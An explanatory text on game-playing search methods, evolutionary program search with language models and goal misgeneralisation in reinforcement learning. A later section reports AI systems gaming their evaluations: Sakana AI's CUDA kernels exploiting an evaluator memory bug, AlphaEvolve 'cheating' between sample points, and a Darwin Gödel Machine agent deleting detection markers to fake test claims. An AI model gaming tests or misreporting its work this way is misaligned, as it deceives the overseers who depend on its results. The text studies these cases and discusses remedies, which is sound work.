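The competition tests whether one program can play many simple arcade-style games, including games the program's designers have never seen. Gaina, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing*, explain that the program does not receive the rules. It sees the score, the positions of objects and a short list of actions, such as moving in four directions or shooting. It has to try an action in the simulator to learn its effect.

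In 40 milliseconds, a typical tree search can simulate about 480 steps of play. With five actions to choose from at each move, there are almost ten million possible sequences of ten moves, and 480 steps are enough to try 48 of them.

### Rolling horizon evolution

Many entrants used Monte Carlo Tree Search. Perez and colleagues introduced an alternative in 2013, rolling horizon evolution, which treats a whole sequence of actions as one candidate and improves it by trial and error. They compared it with tree search in a game about steering to a set of targets as quickly as possible, and Gaina and colleagues describe the results as encouraging. Perez-Liebana and Gaina, in *Planning in GVGAI*, give the steps for each move:

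1. Create a population of random action sequences, all of the same length.
2. Play each sequence through in the simulator and score the final state. The usual evaluator is the game score, plus a large bonus for a win or minus a large penalty for a loss.
3. Keep the best sequence unchanged.
4. Pick two good sequences as parents and combine them into a new one, taking each action from one parent or the other. This is crossover.
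5. Mutate the new sequence by replacing an action with a random one.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there is a full new population, then return to step 2.
7. When time runs out, play the first action of the best sequence.

The program then plans again from the new state, so its horizon moves forward with the game. Engineers in industry use the same principle, which they call model predictive control (Liu, Pérez-Liébana and Lucas, 2016, *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games*).

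The basic version discards its population after every move. A common improvement, the shift buffer, keeps the population but deletes the first action of each sequence, which is now in the past, and adds a random action at the end. For example, "right, right, up, shoot" might become "right, up, shoot, left".

A drawback of mutation is that changing one action also changes what the later ones do. If a sequence leads through a door and its first step changes from "right" to "up", the remaining steps may lead into a wall. Perez-Liebana and Gaina suspect this is why a more selective kind of mutation did poorly. It used UCB1, the bandit rule from tree search, to learn which changes raise the score, but it may have credited a changed action with an effect that came from a later one.

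Forty milliseconds also leave little time to evolve action sequences. With ten sequences of ten actions, the first population uses 100 of the 480 simulated steps, leaving enough for about four more generations. With 24 sequences of 20 actions, the first population uses all 480, so the program just plays the first action of the best random sequence.

Gaina and colleagues tested populations of 1 to 20 action sequences, each 6 to 20 actions long, in 20 games. Agents with larger populations and longer sequences generally won more often, even in the extreme case without any evolution. Within 40 milliseconds, evolution did not find better sequences than random guessing. It did with more simulation, so the time limit caused the failure.

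### Fixed plans and plans that react

Rolling horizon evolution produces open-loop plans, which are fixed sequences of actions. In a closed-loop plan, later actions can depend on what the agent observes along the way.

Suppose the second corridor now ends in two doors, and the robot can choose between them. One door gives +10 and the other −10, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A light in the corridor shows which door is good, but the robot can't see the light from the fork. The safe corridor still gives 6.

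The closed-loop plan "take the second corridor, then open the door that the light indicates" always earns 10. An open-loop planner can only compare the safe corridor with two fixed sequences, one ending at the left door and one at the right. Each of these averages

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

so the planner takes the safe 6. More simulations would only confirm the two zeros. This is a search failure, but a larger budget does not cure it because the best plan is not among the candidates.

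Replanning after each move can help. If the safe corridor gave −1 instead of 6, the planner would enter the second corridor, because 0 is better than −1. Once the robot had seen the light, the next plan would include the right door, and the robot would earn 10. But at the fork, the planner cannot account for how seeing the light would change later plans, so with a safe reward of 6 it chooses the safe corridor and the robot never sees the light.

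Replanning also cannot recover resources that the agent has already spent. Cordeiro, Tardieu and Pautet (2024), in *Shackling Uncertainty using Mixed Criticality in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, consider a drone that must collect data from sensors before their batteries or memory run out, and may also take photos. If strong wind makes the first flights use more energy than expected, the drone may be unable to reach a critical sensor, however well it replans. Their planner therefore uses an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the energy each action needs. The plan is a fixed sequence of actions, except that the drone skips the photos and saves its energy for the sensors if it exceeds the optimistic estimate.

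The competition's standard tree search is open-loop too. Its nodes represent sequences of actions rather than states, so it averages over everything the robot might see after entering the second corridor. Fully closed-loop plans are much larger. If an agent can make one of two observations after each action, a ten-action plan has to specify 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decisions instead of ten. A search with 480 simulated steps could not visit them all.

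Luck can also make an open-loop planner choose the second corridor. The basic evolutionary algorithm simulates each sequence once. If ten of its sequences enter the second corridor and the simulator places the good door at random each time, the chance that at least one scores +10 is 99.9%. That score beats the safe 6, so the robot enters the corridor, sees the light and earns 10. Without the light, the same lucky score would make the robot give up a certain 6 for a gamble worth 0 on average.

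In *Rolling Horizon NEAT for General Video Game Playing* (2020), Perez-Liebana, Alam and Gaina made evolution closed-loop by evolving small neural networks that choose each action from the current state, so a simulated plan could react to events. Across 20 competition games, the networks had a win rate of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary rolling horizon evolution with the same number of simulated steps. However, they set new records in some games that were difficult for other methods. A network may be harder to evolve in so little time than a list of actions.

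### Evolution against tree search

The table shows three comparisons, each with a different measure of success.

| Test | Budget per move | Evolution | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 competition games, share won | 1,000 simulated steps | 44.8% | 42.65% |
| Space battle, points from 100 duels | 10 milliseconds | 50 | 50 |
| Hypersonic, share of 500 duels won | 100 milliseconds | 22.4% | 67.8% |

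The first row comes from Perez-Liebana and colleagues. Results varied so much from game to game that a difference of two percentage points means little. At the competition's usual 480 steps, basic evolution beat tree search on average only when it used large populations.

A better starting population also helps. In *Population Seeding Techniques for Rolling Horizon Evolution in General Video Game Playing*, Gaina, Lucas and Pérez-Liébana (2017) spent half the budget on a tree search and started evolution from the plan it found. This brought evolution up to about the level of tree search, but made it worse in four games where tree search usually does badly, probably because mutation did not change the initial plan enough. In *Statistical Tree-based Population Seeding for Rolling Horizon EAs*, Galván, Gorshkova and colleagues (2020) also improved on the basic version by taking part of the population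 from a tree search.

In the space battle, each player tries to get behind the other's ship. Liu and colleagues counted a draw as half a point, so the even score may mean that most games were draws. The methods' scores differed more against a program that looks only one step ahead. Tree search scored 50.5 out of 100, ordinary evolution scored 58, and a version that evolved the opponent's plans alongside its own scored 87. Tree search may have been at a disadvantage because it modeled the opponent as moving at random. Liu and colleagues tried several variants of the game and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the game's details.

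Hypersonic is a version of Bomberman, in which players place bombs to destroy boxes and must avoid the explosions. In *Developing a Successful Bomberman Agent*, Kowalczyk, Kowalski and colleagues (2022) found that tree search clearly beat evolution, but beam search beat both. Beam search keeps only the best few hundred states at each depth and explores further from those. It won 96.6% of duels against tree search and 99% against evolution. The researchers had put the most work into beam search, but even a plain version of it scored above 80% against the other two.

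Random moves are usually fatal in Hypersonic, which hurt both losing methods. Most of the tree search's random rollouts ended in the agent's death, so the researchers had to keep the penalty for dying small. A large one would have discouraged the agent from placing bombs at all. In the evolved sequences, the program skipped the many actions that were illegal or suicidal, so a sequence of 17 actions often covered far fewer than 17 turns.

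Kowalczyk and colleagues also rewrote the simulator to run about 16 times as fast. Beyond a certain speed, extra simulations hardly made beam search stronger. They then added a check of whether the agent could survive in each state. This cut the number of simulations by about half but still improved results slightly, so better evaluation helped this agent more than further search.

Evolution has an advantage when each turn offers a huge number of options. In Hero Academy, a player can move up to six units per turn, which gives about a million combinations. A tree search cannot try them all even once, but evolution can change one unit's action and keep the rest of a good plan. Gaina and colleagues cite a study in which evolution beat tree search in this game. Tree search may do better when there are few options and one wrong action ruins the rest of the plan, as in Hypersonic, but one game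 is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Distant rewards and changing plans

When every reward lies beyond the planning horizon, all candidate plans can get the same score, and the planner then chooses almost at random. The choice is worse than random in the game Frogs, where the player has to cross a road full of trucks. Most random action sequences end in a collision, so staying put looks better.

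The competition's basic tree search, which looks ten moves ahead, won 13.6% of 500 games of Frogs. Perez-Liebana and Gaina report that a version with a second goal, to visit new parts of the level, won 86.4%. In Survive Zombies, where a good strategy is to find a safe spot and stay there, the same change lowered the win rate from 41% to 22.2%.

This is mainly an evaluation error, since the current score is a poor measure of how close the player is to winning. Looking further ahead could also help, but longer sequences use more of the budget, so the planner can try fewer of them. In another group of experiments, the planner lengthened its sequences only when all the plans scored about the same. This helped tree search in games with rare rewards but halved the performance of evolution, perhaps because the shift buffer did not work well with sequences of changing length.

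A planner that starts from scratch before each move can also switch back and forth between goals. Suppose a robot stands midway between two equally good charging points, each three steps away. If its random samples make the left one look better now and the right one look better a moment later, it turns around. In the worst case, each step is equally likely to go left or right, and the robot takes nine steps on average to reach a charging point instead of three.

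A shift buffer should reduce dithering because the old plan stays in the population and a new plan has to score higher to replace it. The buffer raised win rates for every combination of population size and sequence length tested in the competition games. Keeping the population also roughly doubled the win rate of the basic neural-network version, from 15.5% to 30.5%. Some of this gain probably came from the extra generations that each plan received, rather than from less dithering.

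The evolutionary agent in Hypersonic also tended to plan back-and-forth movement within a single sequence. Kowalczyk and colleagues could not ban such moves, since stepping back is sometimes the right way to avoid an explosion.

### Language-model agents in games that do not wait

A competition program chooses each move within a fraction of a second, so its plan is rarely far out of date. Language-model agents often reason at length in writing before they act, which can take minutes, and most tests pause the world while they reason. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three games that keep running while the agent reasons. In Freeway the agent crosses a busy road, in Snake it collects food without crashing, and in Overcooked it prepares soup with a partner.

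Each game advances after the language model has written a fixed number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default one. The snake, for example, keeps moving in the same direction. The researchers compared two kinds of agent, built on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

- A reactive agent used DeepSeek V3 to choose one action within each step.
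- A planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, to produce a sequence of actions over as many steps as it needed.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the planning agent scored 0.92 when each step lasted 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it lasted 4,000. The reactive agent kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the levels got harder.

In one game of Snake, the planning agent based its route on the snake's position when it started reasoning. The snake kept moving while the agent reasoned, so the plan was stale by the time the agent followed it, and the snake crashed into a wall. Cutting the reasoning short did not solve the problem. With a strict limit on reasoning, R1 scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent.

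Wen and colleagues also asked R1 to write a short program that picks actions from the current state, which is a closed-loop plan. This helped in Freeway, where a simple rule works well. In the other two games it did worse than a plain list of actions, because a good strategy was hard to express in a short program.

Their own method, AgileThinker, runs two language models in parallel. One reasons continuously about a long-term plan, while the other reads this unfinished reasoning along with the latest state and chooses an action before each step ends. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the game sped up, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the levels got harder. It does use more computation in the same time than an agent with one model. The researchers repeated the test with a real clock and six minutes per step:

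| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Six minutes per step is extremely slow for a road-crossing game. Faster language models would allow shorter steps, but agents would still have to decide how long to reason.

How long an agent should reason before moving depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose an agent chooses the right move 60% of the time after reasoning for one step, and 90% of the time after three. If a car has a 10% chance of hitting it during each step, the agent succeeds 54% of the time with short reasoning and 66% with long reasoning (0.9 × 0.9³). If the chance is 25%, short reasoning succeeds 45% of the time and long reasoning 38%.

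Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to make this choice itself. Their games moved much faster, with a step every 50 to 400 tokens. They distinguished losses through inaction, where a car hits the agent while it is still reasoning, from losses through a wrong move. The table shows results from a version of Frogger that the model was not trained on, in which a frog has to cross a road and return.

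| Training | Tokens per step | Lost through inaction | Lost through a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| In a game that waits | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on reasoning | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| With a fixed limit on reasoning | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| The researchers' real-time training | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
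| The researchers' real-time training | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent trained in a game that waits for each move never lost through a wrong move, but it lost every game at the highest speed because of the time limit. It would do better if it reasoned faster, but worse if it reasoned for longer. A fixed limit on reasoning prevents inaction, but the agent then makes far more wrong moves when steps are short. At 400 tokens per step, the fixed limit did slightly better than real-time training, so learning when to stop is mainly useful when steps are shorter.

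The real-time training had three parts, which Schneider and colleagues added one at a time in Snake. With 200 tokens per step, practising in a moving game raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.16 to 0.56. They then gave the agent each new state while it was still reasoning, so it could revise a stale plan, and the score rose to 0.94. With 50 tokens per step, the new states raised the score only from 0.55 to 0.60, probably because the agent had little time to use them. Starting the training at a slow speed and gradually increasing it raised that score to 0.85.

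In these tests, AgileThinker earned only 18% of the possible reward on average in unfamiliar tasks. Its language model had trained in games that wait for each move, and it had at most a tenth as many tokens per step as in the tests by Wen and colleagues. The two studies are therefore compatible, since running two models in parallel can work when each has time to produce something useful, while very short steps may require special training.

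It is unclear how well such training would work outside simple games. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small language model, and their method requires controlling the speed of the environment. Designers can't slow down real traffic, so a robot would have to practise in a simulator, and errors in the simulator's timing could teach it to reason for too long.

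## Evolutionary search over programs: scores won by exploiting the test

Rolling horizon evolution mutates and selects short lists of moves, and a bad list can at worst lose the game. The same process can be applied to whole programs. A program can do anything the computer allows, which may include reading or changing the memory and files of the software that tests it. The program can therefore get a high score by interfering with the test instead of solving the problem.

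Random edits nearly always break a long program, which limited this kind of search for years. Language models can generate edits that often make sense and usually leave the program able to run, so researchers can now evolve much longer programs.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that combines a language model with an automatic evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested it on 67 mathematical problems. It works as follows:

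1. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a numerical score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and asks a language model to write modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
4. The best of them join the population, and the process returns to step 2.

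FunSearch, an earlier system, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve evolves files up to hundreds of lines long and can work with thousands of samples.

For most of the problems, the evolved programs were themselves search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched through millions of candidates.

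One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The best known set had 110 points. Its discoverers suspected that 112 was possible, since the best sets on the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 grids have 28 and 56 points, but they failed to find such a set in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after Georgiev and colleagues advised it that the best sets were probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge. A computer can easily check the result, because there are only 227,920 ways to choose three of the 112 points, and the squared distances are whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors.

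AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved on several, but it also had ordinary search failures. In one problem, which asked for the smallest possible set of points of a certain kind, it got stuck on sets much larger than the known record. When the researchers ran it again with a sentence saying what size was possible, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the record to within a small error.

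Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers. AlphaEvolve has been generally available since July 2026, according to an update to their post.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses a similar method to speed up computation on graphics processors. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming these processors, and a kernel is a small program that performs one operation on them, such as multiplying two matrices. The system writes kernels meant to run faster than the standard implementations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

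In *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models first translate a PyTorch operation into a kernel. They are then given up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and write new ones. The evaluator compares each new kernel's output with PyTorch's and times the kernels whose output matches.

The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations, but the paper's typical results were much smaller. On KernelBench, a set of 250 test tasks, the system produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. Only a few operations ran 50 or more times faster.

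A Twitter user called @main_horse tested the kernels and helped show that some had exploited the evaluation. According to the company's statement, reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness", and it could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, said it had made the evaluation and timing code more robust, and promised to revise the paper and its results. The paper says the memory exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases", while the statement says "a number of cases".

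Neither document explains the exploit in detail, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common one that fits. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the correct answer in memory. If the new kernel's output is assigned to the same memory, the kernel can do nothing and still pass the test in almost no time, because the evaluator finds the correct answer there.

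This is an evaluation error, since the goal was a fast kernel that computes the right answer. More search would not have fixed the error and would have given the system more chances to find such an exploit.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a different fault in some KernelBench tasks, such as those that take the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns a list of *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 1/*n* is therefore correct and very fast. This is an objective error, because the evaluator scores the kernel accurately but the task doesn't test whether the system can write efficient code for a real computation, as the designers intended. METR's filters removed 43 tasks for this and other reasons, while the Stanford lab later repaired most of the faulty tasks it found and replaced those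 it could not repair.

David Ha, Sakana AI's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the real gains would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), supports this estimate. A newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times without the faulty tasks. Some kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

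A few fake speed-ups can greatly change an average. If 190 kernels are really 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and ten falsely appear to be 50 times as fast, the average speed-up is 3.9, while the median is still 1.5. The original paper's medians may therefore have been closer to the truth than the company's headline claim.

Language models can write fast kernels without exploiting the evaluation. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that kernels written entirely by coding agents won a first, a second and a third place in a contest with 245 submissions. A contest result is better evidence than a developer's own benchmark, though its value still depends on how well the organisers' tests measure correctness and speed.

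### Exploits that nobody planned

Researchers had seen evolution exploit faulty tests long before they combined it with language models. Joel Lehman and colleagues asked for examples on mailing lists and published the best of 90 submissions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a system was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program, but the tests checked only whether the output was in order. The evolved program passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

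In another example, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to replicate faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs, so they passed the test and still replicated quickly everywhere else.

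No part of the system had to predict the test or intend to evade it, though the result looks like deception from the outside. Some mutants happened to stop replicating in response to those inputs. Ofria's test left them in the population and removed their competitors, so their descendants took over. Evolutionary search selects by score alone, so a high score from an exploit counts exactly as much as one from a real solution.

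Exploits are harder to notice beforehand in an evolutionary search than in a tree search, because an evolutionary search keeps only programs and their scores. To find an exploit, somebody has to examine the winning program and work out why it scores so well. When a chess program makes a strange move, an engineer can inspect the plan behind it, because the search tree shows which replies the program predicted.

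Language models can propose an exploit deliberately, which random mutation cannot. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many recent cases in which language-model agents appear to have done so, often explaining the exploit in their written reasoning. But an evolutionary system can also exploit a test by accident. A language model might delete a step from a kernel because it wrongly believes the step is unnecessary. If the faulty test accepts the result, the search keeps the incorrect kernel because it is fast.

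Selection can favour an exploit even when users prohibit it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system that evolves coding agents by keeping an archive of them, selecting some as parents and having those parents modify their own code. The agents cannot change how the system selects parents or maintains the archive. In one experiment, the developers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, using markers in the agents' logs to detect such claims. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The score depended on what the detector could find, and agents earned no points for following the instruction.

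Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve too. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator can check it only at a limited number of points. If it checks 1,000 evenly spaced points, a program can raise its score with a function that drops below zero between them. In other cases, the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model, and AlphaEvolve exploited that model's mistakes.

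The evaluator also has to guide the search, which can conflict with making the evaluator exact. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for a way to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs would have, because it rewarded moving two cylinders closer together even before they touched. But such a score may also reward something that only resembles progress, so a strict final check is still necessary.

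### The optimiser's curse

Even without an exploit, the winner's score is usually too high if the measurements are noisy. A kernel's running time, for example, varies a little between runs, and the kernel with the best measured time probably ran faster than usual when it was tested. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is correct on average. The same thing happened to the robot that compared many unfamiliar corridors, all of them worth the same.

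Candidates in an evolutionary search, by contrast, differ in quality. Suppose that true quality and measurement noise each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 normally distributed scores lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an average winning score of about 4.6. The winner's expected quality, given its score *x*, is

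$$E[\text{quality} \mid x] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, x$$

where σ_q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_e that of the noise. Here the fraction is one half, so only about 2.3 of the 4.6 is real. The table shows how this changes with the number of candidates and the amount of noise.

| Candidates | Standard deviation of noise | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
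|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

More search still finds better candidates despite this kind of noise, although the winner's score becomes increasingly exaggerated, but it can make the result worse when some candidates exploit the test. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits the test and scores 100 but has a true quality of 0. A search through 1,000 candidates finds such an exploit about 10% of the time, so the winner's average quality falls only from 2.3 to about 2.1. A search through 100,000 candidates finds one almost every time, which brings the average close to 0. This can happen sooner in evolutionary search, because the highest-scoring programs become the parents of the next ones, so a partial exploit can spread and improve.

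Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, revise some of their numbers but confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Late in an evolutionary search, the surviving programs may be almost equally good, and noise then has more influence on which one wins.

Smith and Winkler corrected for the curse with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This method estimates how much the options really differ and moves each score towards the average accordingly, which halves every score in the example. The ranking stays the same if all scores are equally noisy, but otherwise a precisely measured candidate can overtake one with a higher but less reliable score. A simpler method is to measure the winner again, which would give 2.3 on average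 in the example. Neither method reliably removes an exploit, because an exploit that worked once will probably work again.

### What the remedies cost

Tests held out from the search can reveal programs that work only on the tests used to evolve them. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* ran evolved kernels on new input sizes. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while a kernel for a more complex operation stayed fast. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures reward hacking in a similar way, by giving agents one set of tasks to optimise and evaluating their code on another.

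Held-out tests make evaluation slower, and compiling a kernel to test it on a real processor already takes at least a minute. To save time, Lange and colleagues had language models check each kernel for compilation, memory and numerical errors before the real tests. These checks were 73% to 82% accurate on small, balanced sets of kernels, where guessing would be right half the time. Filtering kernels this way raised the share that worked in the main tests from 55–70% to 80–85%, but the checks are not accurate enough to replace those tests.

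New test inputs don't help if the evaluator is faulty. A kernel that reads the correct answer left in memory will pass with any input. The evaluator has to prevent this, for example by clearing the memory before each kernel runs. If developers repeatedly choose programs by their results on the same held-out tests, those tests become part of the search, and programs can start to exploit them.

An easy way to catch very large false speed-ups is to compare the reported time with the shortest time the hardware physically allows. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. The Stanford lab calculates that an Nvidia H100 processor needs at least 0.138 milliseconds for this at the usual precision for such work, so any faster result must be wrong. But this check would miss a kernel that exploits the test to cut its measured time from 3 milliseconds to 1.

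A mathematical proof can rule out exploits that tests miss, if it proves the right statement. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction for a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Another Google DeepMind system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into a form that a computer could check completely. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

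An exact evaluator can also limit what the search finds. In a problem about points and lines in the plane, rounding errors make it hard to tell whether a point lies exactly on a line. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements are impossible under these restrictions, so the search could not find them.

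The Stanford lab says human review is still necessary and advises people to inspect any high-scoring output. Whenever its researchers fixed the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. The amount of human work varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem for AlphaEvolve in a few hours or less, but in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

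Developers can also miss exploits during review. Sakana AI's researchers had checked their best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for signs of cheating before an outsider helped find the memory exploit. The company had published its kernels with the paper, which made it much easier for others to test them.

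## Reinforcement learning without search: CoinRun and Sokoban

Evolutionary search keeps the programs that score best. Reinforcement learning also uses a score, but it usually adjusts a single policy gradually towards the actions that earned more reward. After training, the agent can feed the current observation into a neural network and take the action it outputs, without comparing alternatives. There is then no search tree to inspect or search budget to raise, so when the agent fails, engineers have to find out what the policy learned. Some of these networks also learn to plan internally, although nobody designed them to.

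### From rewards to a policy

Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action *a* in state *s*. When the agent takes the action, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The rule resembles the Bellman equation, except that it uses one real experience instead of the average over all possible next states.

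Suppose the robot's estimate for opening a door is 4, and it opens the door and receives 10, which ends the episode. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 4.6. If its estimate for entering the corridor that leads to this door is 2, the next trip raises that to 2 + 0.1 × (4.6 − 2) = 2.26, without discounting. The reward behind the door gradually raises the estimates for earlier actions in this way. But the safe corridor gives a reward of 6, and a robot that always took the action with the highest estimate might keep choosing that corridor and never learn that the other is better. Q-learning agents therefore act at random some of the time.

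Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the rest. In many versions, a second output called the critic predicts the expected reward, and the part that chooses actions is called the actor. If the critic predicts 4 and the robot receives 10 behind the left door, training makes "left" more likely, in proportion to the difference of 6. If the robot receives −10 instead, training makes "left" less likely, in proportion to the difference of 14.

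Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for these estimates and probabilities because a table of them would be far too large. DQN is a well-known version of Q-learning, and PPO is a popular policy gradient method.

### The wrong door

Suppose the second corridor again ends in a +10 door and a −10 door, this time with a lamp over the +10 door. During training, the +10 door is always on the left. The robot learns to enter the corridor, steer around any boxes on the floor and open the left door. After deployment, the +10 door and its lamp are on the right. The robot steers around the boxes as skilfully as before, but opens the left door and gets −10.

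"Go left" and "go to the lamp" earned the same reward in training, so the updates did not favour either. Which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn, and going left does not require recognising a lamp. More training in the same building would not help. But if the lamp hung on the right in 2% of training episodes, "go left" would average 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−10) = 9.6 while "go to the lamp" would still earn 10, so training would slightly favour going to the lamp.

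A planner with a correct model of the new building would compare the two doors and open the right one, but the trained policy doesn't compare them. The robot's failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because it has kept its skills but uses them to reach the wrong place.

### Agents that run past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right.

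Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident, so the share of coins it collects is poor evidence of its goal. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. For comparison, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Their agents touched the coin more often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

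The agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each training level. This was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere in a level.

Some wrong goals are harder to remove. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese in a region around that corner, and the agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner already brought an agent close to the cheese.

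Agents can also learn a wrong goal that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In a third game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

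To test whether the CoinRun agents had learned to run right or to run to the wall at the end, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. Yet the critic assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall, and these values did not change significantly when a coin was present. The actor had learned to run right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, when the intended goal was to get the coin.

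Adding search might therefore not fix the failure. A planner that used this critic to evaluate states would still head for the wall, unless it searched far enough ahead to reach the coin. The AlphaZero agents in the altered mazes had a similar problem, because they searched with a correct map but outdated values.

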